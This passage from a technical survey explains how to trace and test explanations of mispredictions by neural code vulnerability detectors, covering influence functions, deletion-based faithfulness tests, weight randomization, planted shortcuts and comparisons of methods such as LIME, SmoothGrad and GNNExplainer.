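The results on s-bAbI and Juliet probably overstate how much closer the network came to the intended rule. Signal-aware recall tests a network on programs that delta debugging has shrunk, and the retrained network had already been trained on programs shrunk in the same way, including ones labelled "healthy" because the bug was gone. A fairer test would use a different kind of edit, such as that of Das and colleagues, who removed flaws by making a buffer large enough.

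This retraining is also unlikely to correct the error in the running example. If no training program changes an index after its last write, deleting tokens from those programs won't produce one that does.

### Tracing the rule to the training data

Training-data attribution asks how Δ, the wrong answer's lead, would change if a particular example had been missing from the training set. Retraining once for every example would answer this directly but take far too long. An influence function estimates the change from the finished model. For a training set of n examples, removing example z changes Δ by approximately

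(1/n) × ∇Δᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L(z) is the model's loss on z, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which accounts for how quickly that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. A negative result means that z pushed the model towards the error.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which is also Δ for one kind of buggy function. Training sets the weight to the average label of ten similar functions, with +1 for "non-buggy" and −1 for "buggy". Seven of the ten are wrongly labeled +1, so Δ is 0.4 and the model wrongly predicts "non-buggy". With squared error (halved, so that H is 1), the formula predicts that removing one of the seven changes Δ by (0.4 − 1)/10, or −0.06. The true change is −0.067, since the average of the other nine is 0.333. The estimate is close, but the engineer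 would have to remove five of the seven to make Δ negative and correct the error.

A model can learn a shortcut from thousands of programs rather than just a few. Krishnan and Wu (2017) observe that every training example often contributes to a prediction to some degree. Their tool, PALM, therefore divides the training data into parts and fits a simple model to each, so that a developer can see which part a misprediction belongs to. A list of the ten most influential programs may still be useful if a few mislabelled near-copies caused the misprediction.

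The other difficulty is the amount of computation. For a model with 125 million weights, H would have about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ entries, so software has to approximate its effect. The method also needs a gradient for every training example, which takes roughly as much computation as one pass of training. The formula assumes that training ended at a point where the loss curves upwards in every direction, which generally isn't true of neural networks, so the estimates can be poor.

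For code models, WheaCha searches for similar training programs without using gradients. If the detector is small, the simplest method may be to remove a suspected group of programs from the training data, retrain with several seeds, and count how many of the errors disappear. Outsiders can't use any of these methods on commercial language models.

In the running example, the cause may be that the training data lack a certain kind of program. Influence scores cover only programs in the training data, so they would spread responsibility for the misprediction over thousands of correctly labelled programs in which the index keeps the same value after the write.

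## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

Every tracing method returns an explanation for any misprediction, and different methods often return different explanations. To choose between them, an engineer has to test their faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation describes what the model computed. Many studies of code models instead measure whether the explanation marks the defective line.

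### Faithfulness and localization agreement

Localization agreement measures whether an explanation marks the defective code, while faithfulness measures whether it reflects what the model relied on. An explanation can do well on both only if the model relied on the defect. When the model is wrong, a faithful explanation may well mark irrelevant code.

*Software Defect Localization Using Explainable Deep Learning* (Ganz, 2023) describes a PHP bug in which the code converts a user-supplied value to a number without checking its type. The detector LineVul flagged the code but missed the bug when an equivalent, more roundabout line replaced the declaration of a 3-by-3 matrix. A faithful explanation of this error would mark the matrix declaration, and its localization agreement would be zero. The printed replacement writes zero as `0o0`, which most C compilers rejected at the time, so LineVul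 may have reacted to the odd notation.

In another of Ganz's cases, the two measures favour different explanations. The XML library libxml2 counts a string's characters in an `int`. If the string is long enough, the count overflows and becomes negative, the program reserves too little memory, and a later copy writes past the end. The detector ReVeal correctly flagged this code. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, and GNNExplainer marked different lines:

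| Method | Marked code | Position | ReVeal's answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | `len++` and `return(len)` | In the function that counts characters | Not vulnerable |
| GNNExplainer | The call that reserves memory | Five lines before the crash | Still vulnerable |

GNNExplainer's line is more useful for finding the crash, but SmoothGrad's lines better explain ReVeal's answer, which depended on them. The count overflows at `len++`, so deleting that line also removes the original fault. ReVeal's dependence on these lines therefore doesn't mean that it used a shortcut.

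People who rate written explanations usually judge them against the code too. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two reviewers rated 205 and 209 of 210 explanations by GPT-5.4 as fully correct, meaning the visible code supported them. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* reports an average explanation rating of 1.94 out of 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and more explanation errors from models that were worse at detection. An explanation that faithfully described why a model made a wrong prediction would score badly on such a scale, because it would have to give a bad reason.

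### Deleting or keeping the marked code

The cheapest test takes two extra runs. The engineer deletes the marked code E from the program x, then runs the model on E alone. With the contrast score Δ as the target, the two measures are

comprehensiveness = Δ(x) − Δ(x without E)

sufficiency = Δ(x) − Δ(E alone)

High comprehensiveness means the wrong answer lost much of its lead without the marked code. Low sufficiency means the wrong answer kept most of its lead with only the marked code. Published versions often use a probability instead of Δ. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) also averages the result over several cut-offs for the number of top-scoring tokens, so that it doesn't depend on just one.

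The invented Δ values from the attribution section illustrate the test on the overflow that the graph network missed. Δ is 1.2 for the full program.

| Marked statement | Δ without it | Comprehensiveness | Δ with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a = 43;` | −1.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 | −2.4 |
| `arr[a] = 'X';` | 3.6 | −2.4 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| `int a = 93;` | 2.4 | −1.2 | 3.0 | −1.8 |

Only `a = 43;` passes the comprehensiveness test. An explanation that marked the faulty write would score perfectly on localization agreement, but deleting the write makes the model's error worse. All three statements pass the sufficiency test, because the model predicts "non-buggy" even when all of them are missing. For a missed vulnerability, a more informative test is to add the marked code to other programs that the model flags correctly and count how many it then misses.

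"Sufficiency" scores can be confusing because papers define them in opposite directions. In *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), the score measures lost confidence, so lower is better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), it counts how often the marked text preserves the prediction, so higher is better. The second paper also deletes the same number of distinct tokens for every method it compares, which matters for code because deleting a 20-token line usually does more damage than deleting a 4-token one.

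### When deletion produces strange code

Deletion may produce a program unlike anything in training, such as one that uses an undeclared variable, which is also a problem in LIME and Shapley values. Deletion also shortens the program. If the network followed rule 3 and classified longer programs as safe, deleting almost any statement would lower Δ, and almost any explanation would look faithful.

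The simplest precaution is to delete the same amount of randomly chosen code several times. If Δ falls as far as it did when the marked code was deleted, the marked code mattered no more to the prediction than random code. This comparison is especially important for sufficiency. *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that even random explanations did well when only the marked nodes of a program graph were kept.

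Another option is to remove code only partly. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses "soft" versions of both measures, which hide part of each token's embedding x according to the token's importance score q, between 0 and 1:

x′ = x ⊙ e, where each eᵢ is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise

This formula is for sufficiency; for comprehensiveness, the probability is 1 − q, so the most important tokens lose the most. The method avoids large gaps, but a half-erased embedding doesn't correspond to any real token either.

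For code, it is usually better to replace the marked part with valid code. Vitale and colleagues suggest that future work on program repair replace statements with paraphrases or small repairs instead of deleting them. In the running example, replacing `a = 43;` with `int c = 43;` keeps the same number of statements, and the program still compiles and overflows.

Small changes can easily reverse a detector's prediction. Cheng and colleagues altered one to three random tokens or graph nodes at a time in functions that seven detectors had correctly flagged. Depending on the detector, 43 to 90 percent of the changes that reversed the prediction touched neither the lines that trigger the vulnerability nor the lines that the repair changed. They conclude that deletion tests are unsuitable for vulnerability detection. But the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how much of each function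 those lines make up. If those lines contain a tenth of the tokens, a random change to one token will miss them 90 percent of the time.

### Repeating the explanation

The engineer should run LIME, GNNExplainer and other randomized methods with about five seeds, and take more samples if the top-ranked lines change between seeds. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) increased the sample size until further increases made no significant difference. For LIME on tabular data, this took 3,000 altered copies of the input.

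The next check is to rename a variable, or make another edit that doesn't change what the code does, and explain the prediction again. If the top five lines before and after the edit have four in common, they contain six distinct lines in total, so their overlap as calculated in *UntrustVul* is 4/6, or 0.67. Sharma and colleagues write that token scores often fluctuate under such edits, and found that their clusters of activations were more robust.

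*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) presents an attack that searches for small changes to a graph that alter the explanation but not the prediction. The explanations often changed greatly. These results show a worst case, and the model may have reached the same prediction in a different way. An engineer should also compare Δ, because if an edit moves it from 1.2 to 3.0, a different explanation may be correct.

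*Explainable Software Defect Prediction* (2021) found that neither LIME nor a similar method, BreakDown, gave consistent explanations across different prediction settings. This doesn't necessarily mean the explanations were untrue of the model, because a setting that changes the model may also change the reasons for its predictions. The study also reports that no explanation reflected the root cause of a predicted defect, but that finding is about locating defects, not about how the model made its predictions.

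A stable explanation can still be unfaithful, since a method that always marked the first line would be perfectly stable. Ganz randomly removed edges from program graphs and measured how many of the most important nodes stayed the same. For ReVeal, eight of twelve methods scored 0.71, compared with 0.07 for random scores. The same eight methods did worse than random in a deletion test. Many of them assigned most of the importance to the root of the syntax tree, although deleting the root nodes lowered ReVeal's accuracy by only 5 percent.

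One can also test whether the marked code is still sufficient for the prediction after restoring some of the other code. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) adds a few unmarked features back and measures how often the prediction stays the same. In one example, LIME and Shapley explanations overlapped considerably but had very different stability rates.

### Randomizing the model's weights

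If an explanation describes what a model learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018):

1. Explain a prediction of the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers, and explain the same contrast again.
3. Continue towards the first layer, with a new explanation at each step.
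4. Calculate the rank correlation between each new explanation and the original.

The correlation should fall towards zero. On image models, plain gradients passed the test, but guided backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive signals back through the network, changed very little. Its highlights mostly followed the edges in the picture. A method for code would fail in the same way if it marked function calls and long lines regardless of what the model had learned.

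The test requires access to the weights but no training. Its result can be distorted if a method multiplies gradients by embeddings, because tokens with large embedding values may keep high scores until the embeddings are randomized too. A pass is also weak evidence. It shows at most that the scores depend on the weights, and even a method that returned new random scores every time would pass.

### Planting a shortcut

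With most mispredictions, nobody knows the right explanation. An engineer can create cases where it is known by training a model to use a particular shortcut:

1. Add a harmless line such as `int q7 = 0;` to 95 percent of the vulnerable training functions and 5 percent of the safe ones, and train a new model.
2. Add the line to safe functions that the model didn't train on, and check that it now flags most of them.
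3. Explain these false alarms, and count how often the method ranks the planted line first.
4. Repeat the explanations on a control model whose training data contain the line equally often in both classes. The method should now mostly ignore it.

In functions of 30 lines, a random ranking would put the planted line first about 3 percent of the time. The second step is essential because a method can't find a shortcut the model didn't learn. FeatureSHAP's test with irrelevant text checks only whether a method ignores input that doesn't matter.

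Cheng and colleagues did something similar without planting a line. They retrained detectors on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions with the same number of lines, so that the two versions differed mainly in the repaired lines. A detector trained this way should rely more on those lines, and a faithful method should mark them more often. The table shows the share of the repaired lines that the top seven nodes covered for ReVeal:

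| Method | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 40% | 68% |
| DeepLift | 73% | 80% |
| GNN-LRP | 73% | 80% |
| GNNExplainer | 57% | 56% |
| PGExplainer | 65% | 50% |

The first three methods use the network's gradients or internal values, and all three moved in the expected direction. The other two learn masks over the graph's edges, and neither improved. However, it isn't clear that ReVeal relied more on the repaired lines after retraining, because hiding them lowered its probability of "vulnerable" by 0.15, compared with 0.18 before. A planted line avoids this uncertainty because the engineer can confirm its effect on the prediction first.

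The main drawback is that the test requires training a new model, which may differ from the one that made the error. A single planted line is also easy to find. A method that finds it could still miss a shortcut based on length or statement order, so it is worth planting one of those too.

### Predicting answers before running the model

The most demanding test is to use the explanation to predict the model's answers on new programs. It needs few runs but a lot of thought, because the engineer has to turn the explanation into a rule that covers cases it wasn't based on. The explanation "the line `a = 43;` mattered" predicts very little, whereas "the network compares the index's last value with the array size" predicts a definite answer for any program that changes the index after a write.

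The engineer writes down the predictions before running the model and includes programs on which competing rules disagree. Suppose the explanation correctly predicts 17 of the model's 20 answers, while always guessing "non-buggy" would get 12. Someone with a 60 percent chance of being right each time would get 17 or more only 1.6 percent of the time, so the explanation is probably at least partly true of the model.

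It helps if a colleague makes the predictions from the written explanation alone, because the engineer may rely on knowledge of the model that the explanation doesn't contain. Even a perfect score supports only the stated rule, not a claim about how the model computes it, since two networks can compute the same rule in different ways.

### How methods compare on code models

Cheng and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on seven vulnerability detectors, using only vulnerable functions that the detectors had correctly flagged. Their results for the detector SySeVR on SARD, a public collection of flawed programs, show how a method's faithfulness can differ from its localization. Each method marked seven tokens. The first column gives the average fall in the probability of "vulnerable" after the marked tokens were altered, and the second gives the share of tokens on repaired lines that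 the method marked.

| Method | Fall in probability | Coverage of repaired lines |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.86 | 21% |
| LRP | 0.69 | 18% |
| Gradient times input | 0.65 | 19% |
| Shapley values | 0.64 | 24% |
| DeepLift | 0.42 | 25% |
| Random tokens | 0.13 | 15% |
| Best possible coverage | | 86% |

LRP and DeepLift pass the output score back through the network's layers, and DeepLift does so relative to a reference input. DeepLift had the highest coverage of the five methods but the lowest score in the deletion test. LIME has an advantage in that test because it also chooses tokens by altering the input and observing the result.

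Cheng and colleagues treat the low coverage as evidence that the deletion test is a poor measure of an explanation. The low coverage could equally mean that the detectors relied on other code, and another of their experiments supports this reading. They took 100 correctly flagged functions from each of six parts of SARD and repaired them in ways that the dataset doesn't use. The seven detectors classified only 10 to 32 percent of the repaired functions as safe. If detectors depend so heavily on familiar repairs, faithful explanations of their predictions would have low coverage.

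Ganz's comparison covers twelve methods and three graph networks. It deletes the highest-scoring nodes in increasing numbers and measures how much the detector's performance falls. These are some of the results, where higher is better:

| Method | Devign | ReVeal | BGNN4VD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| CAM | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
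| GNNExplainer | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

None of the twelve methods beat random scores on all three detectors. CAM, which scores nodes by their activations in the last graph layer, was the only method that beat them on ReVeal, but it did worse than random on BGNN4VD, a detector for Java code. So an engineer can't assume that a method that worked well on one model will work well on another. The Devign results are the least reliable because that detector was right only 56 percent of the time, so its performance had little room to fall.

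These scores are also a poor guide to mispredictions because they depend on accuracy over many functions, and deleting the code that caused an error can raise accuracy. The change in Δ is the better measure for a single wrong answer.

### Disagreement between methods

In the libxml2 example, SmoothGrad, GNNExplainer and GradCAM each marked different lines for the same prediction. Cheng and colleagues describe similar disagreement among five methods on bugs in tcpdump and curl, two networking tools. ReVeal flagged both bugs, but none of the methods marked the line that the repair changed.

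*Order in the Court* (2021) measured disagreement on text with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two methods rank the tokens in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Attention flow, which traces attention through all of a model's layers, had an average τ between 0.02 and 0.24 with five other methods. Ignoring ties, attention flow and each of these methods put a random pair of tokens in the same order only 51 to 62 percent of the time. Agreement was low even with two methods that, like attention flow, are supposed to give Shapley values.

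Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, because they may use different baselines. But an engineer who tries five methods and reports only the most plausible explanation has learned little about the model. It is better to run the same deletion test on all five explanations, with each marking the same amount of code, and report where they differ.

### Whether explanations help developers

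The evidence that explanations help developers find the cause of a model's error is weak. The surveys by Vitale and colleagues and Wang and colleagues collected only opinions. In their literature review, Cao and colleagues found no consensus on how to evaluate explanations in software engineering. Many evaluations relied on the researchers' intuition about what makes a good explanation.

Ganz measured a practical benefit to a fuzzer rather than to a person. A fuzzer generates inputs in search of crashes, and a directed fuzzer tries to reach particular lines. A directed fuzzer targeting lines selected using SmoothGrad reproduced seven known vulnerabilities faster than an undirected one. One took 11 minutes instead of 30, and another took three and a half hours, while the undirected fuzzer failed to reproduce it in 24 hours.

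Much of this benefit may come from knowing which function to search. For two of the three programs, random lines from functions known to contain bugs led to crashes at nearly the same rate as lines from most of the explanation methods. The experiment was also about finding bugs in code, so it doesn't show that the explanations would help someone work out why a detector was wrong.

Researchers could run a more direct experiment on a model with a planted shortcut. They could give one group of developers the real scores for several false alarms, a second group the same scores in shuffled order, and a third group only the code. If the first group identified the planted line much more often than the other two, the explanations would have helped.

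### A minimum standard for reporting

An engineer who reports why a model made an error should give enough detail for someone else to check the claim. The table lists the minimum detail needed and fills it in for the running example. The error in that example is from a published source, but the other results are invented.

| What to report | Running example |
|---|---|
| The exact input and model, and evidence for the correct answer | Five lines of C, the saved network, and a memory checker's report of the overflow |
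| The two answers compared, and Δ | "Non-buggy" leads "buggy" by 1.2 |
| The method, and what replaced missing code | Exact Shapley values for three statements, with missing nodes deleted |
| Δ without the marked code, and without other code of similar size | −1.8 without `a = 43;`, but 2.4 and 3.6 without the other two statements |
| Δ after a valid replacement | −1.5 with `int c = 43;` instead |
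| Agreement across repeats, harmless edits and a second method | `a = 43;` has the highest score after all five edits, and with LIME |
| Predictions written down beforehand, and a simple baseline | 17 of 20 correct, compared with 12 for always guessing "non-buggy" |
| Localization agreement, reported separately | Zero, because `a = 43;` isn't the defect |

Weight randomization and planted shortcuts test the explanation method, so one result for each method and type of model is enough, as long as the report identifies the model tested. If the engineer has run only the deletion test, they should claim only that the network's answer on this program depended on `a = 43;`. To claim that the network compares the index's last value with the array size, they also need to test the predictions on new programs.
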